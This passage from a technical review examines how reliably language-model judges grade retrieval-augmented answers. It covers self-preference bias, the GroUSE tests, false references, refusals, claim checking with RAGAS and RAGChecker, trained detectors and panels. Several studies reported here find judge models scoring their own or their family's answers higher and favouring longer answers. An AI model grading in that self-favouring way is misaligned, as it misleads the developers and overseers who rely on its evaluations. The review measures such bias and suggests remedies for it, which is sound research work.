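| Mistral system | 88 | 80 |
| Llama system | 68 | 55 |
| Mistral's lead | 20 | 25 |

The 5-point change in the lead is the useful figure because general leniency cancels out. But the judges may also disagree for reasons unrelated to family, such as a preference for longer answers. Determining which lead is closer to the truth requires human grades.

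Using a different model from the same family as the judge probably doesn't reduce the bias much. In the medical study, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That figure includes models ranking their own answers, but the average for those alone was 1.22, which implies that models also ranked the other answer from their family more than one place higher than outsiders did.

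Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent either. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found that all 12 judges of image captions favoured their own captions, and that some related models favoured each other's. The researchers suspect that shared components and overlapping training data are the cause.

### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to any system in the comparison. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving a model family for judging, but warns that the bias may persist because models share training data. If all the systems use the same model to write answers, as in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, any preference for that model should affect them about equally. This makes the comparison safer, but the scores may still be too high.

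The label experiment shows why a prompt should never identify the judge as the answer's author. Hiding authorship takes no extra work, but the medical results show that it won't remove a preference for familiar style.

Rewriting the answers in a common style addresses that preference more directly, but it is risky when judges are grading groundedness. A rewrite that changes "may bind" to "binds" adds an unsupported claim that the original system never made. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked that their rewrites kept the meaning by comparing vectors of whole answers, which could easily miss a change that small. The rewriting model may also introduce a style that one of the judges prefers.

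Grading each quality separately may reduce self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally. Comparing the answers on one dimension at a time reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. They also found that more capable models were not reliably fairer, so an upgraded judge still needs to be checked for bias.

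The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter control, found inconsistent effects and an apparent increase in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference when judges checked simple instructions.

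Combining judges from several families usually reduces the bias without eliminating it. In the checklist study, a majority vote of five judges was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference. However, Awuni and colleagues found that panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

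## Cases in which a zero-shot judge fails

A panel of judges can't correct a mistake that all its members make, and some kinds of answer mislead most judges, such as answers that repeat a false source, refusals to answer, and long reports with one faulty passage. A random sample may contain few of these, so a judge can match human grades well overall and still get nearly all of them wrong. Researchers therefore write test cases for particular failures and count how many a judge passes.

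### GroUSE and its 144 tests

Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024), in *GroUSE*, list seven ways in which a retrieval-augmented answer can fail, and match each to a grade that should reveal it:

| Failure | Grade that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| The answer contains irrelevant information | Relevance |
| The system answers although the documents contain no answer | Verdict on whether it should have refused |
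| The answer leaves out relevant information from the documents | Completeness |
| The system wrongly claims that the documents contain no answer | Verdict on whether it should have answered |
| The system rightly refuses but adds unrelated information | Usefulness |
| A citation is missing or wrong | Groundedness |
| The answer distorts a fact or adds an unsupported one | Groundedness |

Completeness resembles recall, but the standard is the documents instead of a reference answer.

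The benchmark has nine questions, such as why the Pantheon's dome is so solid, with 16 tests for each. In seven of the 16, the situation is awkward but the answer deserves full marks. In the other nine, the answer contains a fault, often a subtle one. Each test sets an acceptable range for every grade, so a judge can fail by being too harsh on the first group or too lenient on the second.

Muller and colleagues prompted general models directly, using up to four calls per answer. Each prompt also contained a model answer for comparison, without identifying it as such. These are the pass rates, averaged over the six grades:

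| Judge | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 | 95.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 83.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.2% |

All these models are now outdated. GPT-4o may have done worse than the older GPT-4 because the researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4, using 16 practice tests.

Two popular evaluation tools, RAGAS and DeepEval, also used GPT-4 but reached each grade in several steps. They report proportions, so three annotators estimated what share of each answer's facts was relevant and what share the documents supported. Both tools failed many of the tests, which required a score within 0.2 of the annotators' average. RAGAS scored the groundedness of an answer about Pluto and Neptune at 0.75, although the documents supported every fact in it. RAGAS also scored the relevance of an answer about the Pantheon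 at 0.72, although the annotators considered all of it relevant. The comparison with direct prompting is not quite even, because only the direct prompts included a model answer.

### Why a high correlation can hide these failures

Suppose people and a judge grade 1,000 answers from 1 to 5, and the people use each grade equally often. The judge agrees with the people on 980 answers. The other 20 are correct refusals, which the people grade 5 and the judge grades 1. The correlation between their grades is still 0.92, even though the judge makes the largest possible error on every correct refusal.

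GroUSE contains a real example. Prometheus 2 8x7B is a version of the general model Mixtral 8x7B with extra training as a grader. Its grades correlated more closely with GPT-4's than Mixtral's did, but it passed far fewer tests:

| Judge | Relevance: correlation with GPT-4 | Relevance: tests passed | Completeness: correlation with GPT-4 | Completeness: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.59 | 81% | 0.43 | 61% |
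| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.64 | 62% | 0.62 | 25% |

Prometheus 2 learned to give grades from 1 to 5, but some of the tests require the judge to leave a grade blank, which probably explains part of its poor result. A developer who checked only the correlation on ordinary answers would not have noticed this problem.

### When the judge relies on memory instead of the source

A groundedness judge that relies on facts it learned in training may wrongly mark down an answer that faithfully repeats a false source, or wrongly accept a true addition, such as epigen, that no passage mentions.

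Ordinary test sets rarely reveal this habit. Most of their sources are true, so a judge usually gives the same grade whether it relies on its memory or on the source. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) makes a similar point about instructions, noting that most judging tasks use criteria a model would have learned in training anyway. It describes mixed evidence on whether judges take in new information from the prompt.

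GroUSE uses absurd documents to test whether a judge relies on the source or on its own memory. In 18 of its tests, the answer faithfully repeats ridiculous facts from documents written by GPT-4. A judge should give such answers full marks for groundedness. As a judge, GPT-4 failed 11 of the 144 tests on groundedness, but the pass rates combine all types of test, so they don't show how many of those failures, if any, involved absurd documents.

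False reference answers provide a clearer test. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Human experts marked six models' answers to these questions correct or incorrect. The researchers then changed what the judges received as a reference. In the false versions, they kept the style but altered a fact or a step so that the final answer was wrong. These are the combined results of five judges on questions that GPT-4o could answer:

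| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
| Correct, written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| False | 0.21 |

A judge that strictly followed the false references would mark almost every answer incorrect, which gives a kappa of 0. One that ignored them would score about 0.46, the same as with no reference. The observed kappa lies between these values. The judges wrongly rejected many correct answers, but they also passed some that conflicted with the reference. Most of these exceptions were mistakes, such as finding agreement where there was none. In a few, the judge identified the reference as wrong and accepted the answer despite the conflict.

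Overruling a bad reference lets the judge accept a correct answer, but a company that wants answers to match its own documents needs the judge to follow those documents. Bad references are common. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for the older benchmark were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

All five judges date from 2024, and newer models may handle such conflicts differently. A developer can test a judge by replacing EGF with an invented name in both the passage and the answer, which should not change the groundedness grade.

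### Questions that the context cannot answer

Suppose a user asks which molecules bind to EGFR, and the retrieved passages describe its role in lung cancer but name no such molecules. The right reply is that the documents don't contain the answer. Most quality grades don't suit this reply, because it makes no claim about EGFR to check, doesn't supply what the user asked for, and contains few useful facts. On the CCRS scales, it could score high for coherence but low for relevance and density. An invented list of molecules would probably score higher on those last two.

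If the passages do name the molecules, the same reply is a failure. To detect the failure, the judge has to find the names in the passages itself, because the reply doesn't show where they are.

In GroUSE, the judge handles refusals by leaving some grades blank. It leaves relevance blank if the system refused to answer, and completeness blank if the documents contain no answer. Software then checks which grades are blank to determine whether the system was right to answer or refuse. GPT-4 passed 98.6% of the tests on these verdicts, and GPT-4o passed 83.3%.

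When the prompt omitted the model answer, GPT-4's pass rate on the verdicts apparently fell from 92% to 31%. The drop is probably an error in the software or the table, because GPT-4 still passed 94% of the tests on relevance and 85% on completeness. If the verdicts depend only on which of those two grades are blank, at least 78% of them should have been right.

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested refusals on a larger scale. Their ContextualJudgeBench contains 2,000 pairs of answers in eight groups, and in each pair one answer is better for a known reason. The instructions tell the judge to check first whether a refusal is justified, then to compare groundedness, completeness and conciseness in that order. The judge sees each pair in both orders and has to choose the better answer both times, so random guessing scores 25%. These are the percentages for three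 general models and RAGAS:

| Why one answer is better | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It answers an answerable question; the other refuses | 96.0 | 92.0 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| It refuses an unanswerable question; the other invents | 48.4 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| Groundedness, answers to questions | 84.4 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 78.8 |
| Groundedness, summaries | 59.2 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 54.4 |
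| Completeness, answers to questions | 48.4 | 41.2 | 39.6 | 22.4 |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7 | 60.6 | 56.2 | 23.1 |
| Conciseness, answers to questions | 15.3 | 20.4 | 12.9 | – |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0 | 26.2 | 22.5 | – |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.9 | 45.8 | – |

The best of the 20 models, o1, averaged only 55.3%. It nearly always recognised when a refusal was wrong, but it consistently preferred a correct refusal in less than half of cases. A judge that always preferred a substantive answer would score 100% in the top row and 0% in the second, so this preference may explain some of o1's success in the top row.

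The low conciseness scores suggest that the judges prefer longer answers. When judging answers to questions, all three models scored worse than chance on conciseness, and the padded answers were more than twice as long as the concise ones. Telling the judge to compare a single named quality helped most with conciseness and correct refusals, but the gains were small.

Judges also made some correct choices for the wrong reason. For six of the judges, GPT-4o checked the explanations to determine whether each choice was based on the right quality. Counting only correct choices made for the right reason lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. Wrong reasons occurred mostly in comparisons of completeness and conciseness, while judges usually decided refusals and groundedness for the right reason.

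*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 newer judges on pairs of conversations about a document, where one conversation in each pair contained a single flaw. The judges had to pick the better conversation and identify for themselves the faulty turn and the type of flaw. The seven types include unnecessary refusals and invented answers to unanswerable questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, and it named each type of flaw at a rate within 2 percentage points of the actual rate. The weakest judges named unnecessary refusals about 18 points too rarely and "evasion" up to 42 points too often, so they probably mistook many refusals for vague answers. The ranking uses relative ratings, which don't show how often even the best judge was right.

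Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, and four rewritten prompts did not make it as accurate as Sonnet or its predecessor, Opus 4.6. However, GPT-5.5 had written the conversations used for this ranking. When Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, it rose from 11th place to third, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, and Gemini stayed first. Self-preference therefore affected the positions of both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

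For many real questions, the context contains only part of the answer. A good reply gives that part and says that the rest is missing. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested a prompted judge on 20 replies to such questions, asking whether each reply contained an unsupported or added claim. The judge agreed with the author's labels on 19. RAGAS gave all 20 replies less than full marks for groundedness, including the five in which the author had found no such claim.

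The choice of judge also affected which system looked better. In a separate comparison on 30 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat another model by 0.10 on boundary accuracy when Haiku itself was the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, the difference was −0.02 and the two models were indistinguishable. These samples are tiny, but they show that rankings on partly answerable questions can be fragile.

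### Questions that the judge cannot answer itself

A judge that grades correctness without a reference will tend to accept answers that share its own mistakes and reject correct ones. Krumdick and colleagues tested this by having the judges answer the questions too. They then calculated each judge's kappa separately for the questions it had answered correctly and incorrectly:

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, human reference |
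|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, agreement was close to chance on questions the judge could not answer. A human reference restored agreement for all five judges, and the small Qwen 2.5 7B did better with a reference than GPT-4o did without one. The kappas in different columns come from different questions with different mixes of right and wrong answers, so GPT-4o's 0.81 doesn't mean it graded hard questions better than easy ones.

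GPT-4o still judged poorly when it wrote its own reference for a question it could not answer. Its kappa when choosing between two answers was 0.16 on such questions, compared with 0.86 on questions it could answer. Its references worked nearly as well as human ones once people had confirmed that they were correct, so a person doesn't have to write every reference from scratch.

The experts marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong, and the researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary answers with debatable details.

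The control experiments by Roytburg and colleagues fit this pattern. Newer models can answer more questions, which should shrink the problem, and the gains Norman and colleagues measured from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 suggest that it has. However, a judge's general knowledge will not include private facts such as a company's unpublished refund policy. A developer can have the judge answer a sample of questions with trusted answers. If it gets many wrong, it needs a reference to grade the correctness of answers to similar questions.

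### Specialist fields and other languages

Specialists may care about faults that a general instruction doesn't mention. In technical support, an answer can be relevant and grounded but repeat a step the customer has already tried, or change one character in a command.

Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, wrote a judging prompt for such cases. Their judge, GPT-4, sees the customer's case, the earlier conversation and the retrieved passages, and gives eight grades in one call. Two experts checked 60 replies. The judge agreed with them 88% of the time on unsupported claims, 91% on whether commands and identifiers were intact, and 84% on whether the advice fitted the case.

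The paper gives no kappa alongside these seemingly strong figures. The judge's average scores for intact commands were between 0.93 and 0.96 across the full test, so a judge that passed every reply might have matched the experts about as often. The paper also compares the judge with the experts' majority vote, but there is no majority when two experts disagree.

*BizSage* (2026) reports good agreement between GPT-4o and human experts in business research. Five annotators with doctoral-level training in economics or business graded 100 outputs from seven systems, and GPT-4o's scores had a Spearman correlation above 0.75 with their average on every criterion. The correlations were highest for relevance and groundedness. The researchers chose outputs that covered the full range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The paper also concludes that the scores are well calibrated,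 but correlation doesn't measure calibration.

On financial tasks, a judge's reliability varies with the decision it has to make. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), finance professionals and people with investment experience agreed with the judge 78.7% of the time on the better of two pieces of personal advice, where chance is 50%, and 52.7% of the time on the best of several fund commentaries, where chance is 20%. *SECQUE* (2025), a benchmark of financial analysis, found that its judge was very good at recognising fully correct answers but weaker at separating partly correct answers from wrong ones. A developer could use such a judge to approve good answers, but should be careful about using it to decide which of the rest to repair.

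*LEXam* (2025) compared language-model judges with three legal experts at grading law exam answers. Its test leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining experts at least about as well as the omitted expert does. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each passed with a success rate of 0.67, meeting this standard for two of the three experts. Taking the lowest grade from several models raised the rate to 1.00, which suggests that single judges were too generous.

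*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for the body that hears public procurement appeals in Poland. Another language model graded their answers, and its grades differed substantially from those of the examining committee. The exam was specialised and in Polish, so the study can't show which of these caused the disagreement.

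The earlier results on German answers about a fantasy game and on the Thai bar exam have the same problem. To isolate the effect of language, a study would need the same questions and answers in two languages, with fluent speakers grading both sets.

The evidence on subject matter is slightly better. RankJudge covers machine learning, biomedicine and finance, and the judges ranked in broadly the same order in all three. This suggests that a judge that does well in one technical field is a reasonable first choice in another. It doesn't show that the judge agrees with specialists, because a program inserted flaws of general types and supplied the labels.

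### Long reports by research agents

A deep research agent searches repeatedly and writes a report that can run to many pages. Judging such a report combines several of the difficulties above, because the judge has more claims to check, more sources to compare them with, and often no reference answer. Even on the much shorter texts in ContextualJudgeBench, judges tended to be less accurate as answers and contexts grew longer, and answer length generally mattered more than context length.

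*Time to REFLECT* (2026) measured how well 14 judges notice a single fault in an agent's work. The researchers took records of agents' steps and finished reports, and had a language model insert one fault into each, such as a missing piece of evidence or a badly chosen search tool. Everything else stayed the same. Two annotators confirmed each fault, with a kappa of 0.86 between them. The judge then scored the original and the altered version separately, and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. The benchmark has 140 pairs with faults in reasoning, 132 with faults in the use of tools and 200 with faults in the report. These are the success rates for six of the judges:

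| Judge | Reasoning | Use of tools | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 3.8% | 14.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge in RankJudge, was only mediocre here, so doing well on one kind of test does not mean a judge will do well on another. No judge was best at everything. GPT-5.3-Codex led on tools and reports but scored well below GPT-OSS-120B on reasoning.

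A success rate below 50% doesn't mean that a judge scored the faulty version higher, because equal scores count as failures. Qwen3-32B failed on all 140 reasoning pairs, most likely because it gave both versions the same score nearly every time. Ties were also a problem in CCRS, but a less serious one.

The judges did better when they scored individual passages of a report against a list of criteria. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. When they gave each passage a single overall score instead, GPT-5.4 reached only 34.8% and Gemini 23.2%.

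Judges more often detected accurate, well-written passages that were off the user's topic when they were given the whole report. A developer who grades long reports therefore needs to check each passage for local errors and separately check the whole report for relevance. Doing both costs more, and even at the better detection rates, judges missed over 40% of the inserted faults.

Developers also use judges to pick the best of an agent's attempts. When the judge had to score the original above all of its four to seven faulty versions, success rates fell further, especially for records of the agents' steps. The inserted faults were small and deliberate, and natural mistakes may be more obvious. But a judge that gives a sound report and a faulty one the same score doesn't help developers choose between them.

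## One prompt compared with claim checking, trained judges and panels

Judges found more of the faults planted in long reports when they graded passages separately. Claim checking goes further by splitting an answer into single facts and grading each one. Some developers instead train a small model to do the grading, or have several models vote. These methods need more computing or human labelling than a single prompt, so they are worthwhile only if they produce better or more useful grades.

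### What a single call leaves out

A single grade does not show which part of an answer is wrong, which matters most when someone has to repair the answer. A lawyer correcting an answer, for example, needs to know which citation does not support it. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, mostly by citing real sources that did not support them.

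The grade also doesn't show how the judge weighed the faults. If one in four claims is unsupported, one judge might deduct 25 points and another 60, while claim checking applies a fixed formula.

Suppose a system retrieves 20 chunks of 300 tokens, as in the CCRS test, and writes an answer with four claims. The rough costs of one groundedness grade are:

| Method | Model calls | Times the 6,000-token context is read | Labelled examples needed to build it |
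|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1 | 1 | None |
| RAGAS | 2 | 1 | None |
| RAGChecker, checking every claim against every chunk | 81 | 4 | None |
| Trained detector | 1, to a small model | 1 | Many, written by people or a model |
| Panel of three | 3 | 3 | None |

CCRS was much faster than RAGChecker because it made fewer calls, but fewer calls do not always save time. RAGVUE (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) splits an answer into claims and checks them in one call. It took 18.9 seconds per question, compared with 18.3 for RAGAS, though both tools also computed other scores in that time.

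### How RAGAS and RAGChecker score the same answer

The reference answer to the question about which molecules bind to EGFR lists seven. Suppose the retrieved passage names EGF, TGF-alpha and amphiregulin but wrongly adds nerve growth factor, and the system answers, "EGF, TGF-alpha, epigen and nerve growth factor bind to EGFR."

RAGAS, which Es, James and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Ragas*, first has a model split the answer into statements, with one worked example in the prompt. Here that gives four, one for each molecule. In a second call, the model compares each statement with the context, explains its reasoning briefly and decides yes or no. The groundedness score is the share of supported statements:

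faithfulness = supported statements / all statements = 3 / 4 = 0.75

To score relevance, RAGAS has a model read the answer and write several questions that the answer might address, such as "Which molecules bind to EGFR?" Software converts these and the user's question into vectors, then averages the similarity between each generated question and the user's. The answer in this example would score close to 1, and it would probably score about as high if the user had asked which molecules *block* EGFR, because the two questions differ by one word.

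RAGChecker also uses the reference answer. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe in *RAGCHECKER* how a model extracts claims from both the answer and the reference, then checks whether other texts support them:

| Molecule named in the answer | In the context? | In the reference? | RAGChecker's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGF | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| TGF-alpha | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Epigen | No | Yes | Correct, from the model's own knowledge |
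| Nerve growth factor | Yes | No | Incorrect, copied from the context |

Faithfulness is again 0.75. Precision, which compares the claims with the reference instead, is also 3/4. Recall is 3/7, and the harmonic mean of precision and recall is 0.55. RAGChecker also measures how much of the useful context the answer included. The passage contained three of the seven correct molecules and the answer used two of those three, which gives 2/3.

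With these categories, a developer can tell whether the model copied an error from a bad document or added a fact from memory. A single groundedness grade of 75 would not show the difference.

### The early comparisons with people

Es and colleagues tested RAGAS on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For groundedness, ChatGPT answered each question once with the page and once without it, and two annotators chose the more faithful answer. For relevance, ChatGPT wrote one normal answer and one deliberately incomplete one. The researchers then compared RAGAS with scores from 0 to 10 that the same model, GPT-3.5, gave directly.

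Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, repeated the comparison with Gemini models in English and Romanian. These are the English results, with the original ones for comparison, as the percentage of pairs on which the method and people preferred the same answer:

| Judge | Groundedness, RAGAS | Groundedness, direct score | Relevance, RAGAS | Relevance, direct score |
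|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 72 | 78 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 | 85 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 86 | 84 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94 | 90 | 84 | 89 |

With GPT-3.5, claim checking beat direct scoring by 23 points on groundedness. With Gemini 3 Pro, its lead was only 4 points in English and 2 in Romanian, and direct scoring did better on relevance in both languages. With the other two Gemini models, claim checking still led by 10 points or more on groundedness.

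Ties may account for part of these gaps. Es and colleagues broke ties at random, so ties on 56% of the pairs would have reduced accuracy to 72% even if the direct scores never ranked the worse answer higher. Gemini 3 Pro's direct scores for Romanian source passages matched people's judgments on 0% of pairs, which is hard to explain unless ties counted as failures. Some of RAGAS's lead may therefore come from its finer scores. The pairs Es and colleagues used were also easy, since an answer written without the source usually differs from a grounded one by more than a single wrong detail.

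Ru and colleagues tested RAGChecker on 280 pairs of answers from eight systems. Two annotators judged which answer was better and by how much, and the researchers correlated their preferences with the differences in each tool's scores. For the other tools, they reported the score that did best:

| Score | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
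| RAGAS answer similarity | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| TruLens answer relevance | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| ARES answer relevance | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| The other annotator | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

RAGChecker's scores came closest to the annotators' judgments, but the table includes no single-call judge that compares the answer with the reference. RAGAS answer similarity compares vectors of the two texts, and the relevance scores do not use the reference. The result therefore can't show whether RAGChecker did better because it split the answer into claims or because it had the reference.

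### Whole answers and claims with newer judges

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) isolated the effect of splitting by varying whether the prompt told the judge to split the answer, the reference, both or neither. The judge always received the reference, and in a single call it did any splitting and then labelled the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported.

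The incomplete answers came from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and contained only the first half of those answers. The false ones came from TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions. These are the accuracies for two of the judges:

| What the judge splits | ASQA, Opus 4.6 | ASQA, GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 | TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | Tokens per ASQA call, Opus 4.6 |
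|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 72.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 493 |
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 570 |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 631 |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 852 |

On ASQA, splitting the answer into claims worked worse than splitting neither the answer nor the reference. A judge that splits "EGF, TGF-alpha and amphiregulin bind to EGFR" finds three supported claims but has no list of the four molecules the answer leaves out. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer. Splitting the reference instead, which is essentially how nugget recall works, raised this to 87%.

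Splitting doesn't always help. On a third set, whose answers are lists, judges that didn't split anything were already more than 99% accurate. Splitting the reference used 63% to 69% more tokens and made almost no difference.

The best method also depends on what the label means. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and counted nine incomplete but true ASQA answers as supported. By that standard, splitting the answer worked best for all three judges tested, but it beat leaving the answer whole by only one or two answers. Zhang's supported answers were also exact copies of the reference, which makes them easier to recognise than real supported answers.

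Direct comparisons on groundedness are much smaller. In the pilot on partly answerable questions, RAGAS agreed with the author on 15 of the 20 replies, while the prompted judge agreed on 19. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* explains that RAGAS counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and even correct admissions such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

Claim checking with a strong current model still agrees with human graders less than they agree with each other. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, RAGAS scores from GPT-5.1 correlated with two people's grades at just over 0.77 on 50 answers, while the two people's grades correlated with each other at 0.96. The study did not test a direct score from GPT-5.1, so we can't tell whether splitting the answers into claims helped.

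### Errors that the extra steps add

The way a model splits the EGFR answer can change its groundedness score:

| Split | Supported statements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One statement for each molecule | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Whole sentence, judged strictly | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Whole sentence, passed on partial evidence | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Four molecules plus four trivial statements, such as "EGFR is a receptor" | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |

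The last row assumes that the passage also supports the trivial statements. Real systems make both kinds of mistake. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers tended to accept unsplit statements when the evidence supported only part of them. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites research in which trivial claims inflated scores and splitting helped weak checkers more than strong ones. The narrower gap with Gemini 3 Pro fits that pattern.

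Bad splits seem fairly rare. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a tool for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of the 120 splits examined, including five that slightly changed the meaning. Correcting them changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims. Only one claim misstated its source, but 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

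Technical material may be harder to split into separate claims. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, modified RAGAS to show its intermediate steps. RAGAS sometimes split one simple statement into several and left complex ones only partly split, although the groundedness scores still broadly agreed with expert judgment.

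They trusted the relevance scores much less, because vector similarity can be high even for unrelated sentences. With Mistral-7B and correctly retrieved passages, average relevance ranged from 0.55 to 0.90 depending on which model produced the vectors. A fixed pass mark of 0.7 would therefore be stricter for some of those models than for others.

Even when an answer is split into claims perfectly, small checking errors accumulate. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and the errors are independent, about a third of fully grounded answers with 20 claims will score below 1. A developer who treats every score below 1 as a sign of an unsupported claim will get many false alarms.

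Every extra call also adds a reply that software may fail to read. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) ran ten judges built from small open models. All ten gave a usable verdict on 95% of the pairs in one dataset but only 79% in another. Larger models fail less often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), fewer than 0.1% of the verdicts were unreadable by software.

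### Trained judges

ARES trains small models to grade retrieval-augmented answers. According to *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), it trains them on synthetic examples, then uses a small set of human grades to correct the results statistically. Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026), in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, write that ARES provides confidence intervals but takes more human effort and has to be adapted to each subject.

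ARES's low correlations in the RAGChecker test are weak evidence against trained judges, because Ru and colleagues replaced each tool's usual model with Llama-3-70B where they could, and because a relevance score shouldn't be expected to measure correctness or completeness.

A specialised groundedness detector is a model trained on answers whose unsupported parts people or another model have marked. Chen and colleagues, who built the long-context benchmark TRIVIA+, compared a detector fine-tuned from Mistral-7B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet used zero-shot. The table gives F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad answers caught:

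| Test material | Trained Mistral-7B | Zero-shot Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (errors written on purpose) | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| RAGTruth | 0.671 | 0.617 |
| TRIVIA+, all | 0.663 | 0.694 |
| TRIVIA+, contexts over 5,000 characters | 0.504 | 0.621 |

Training helped greatly with artificial errors and modestly with the natural errors in RAGTruth. On TRIVIA+, the general model did better than the trained detector, especially on long contexts. The detector also depended on clean training data. When the researchers changed 15% of its training labels, its F1 on TRIVIA+ fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643.

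Skill at one kind of error may not carry over to another dataset. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a good one, where 50% is guessing:

| Detector | RAGTruth | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-L | 92% | 66% | 77% | 61% |
| HDM-2-3B | 88% | 75% | 84% | 70% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 63% | 83% | 81% | 72% |

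LettuceDetect most likely leads on RAGTruth because it was trained on that dataset's examples. A developer who chose a detector by RAGTruth scores alone would pick LettuceDetect, which did worst on HDM-Bench.

Strong general models have largely caught up with trained ones in accuracy, as the LLM-AggreFact scores showed, but trained models can still be much cheaper to run. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. Its scores correlate strongly with those of the slower claim-checking method it replaces. A company that checks every live answer may save enough to pay for the training.

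### Panels and shared mistakes

If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made errors independently, their majority verdict would be right 97% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, it would be right only 90% of the time, and the panel would still cost three times as much as one judge.

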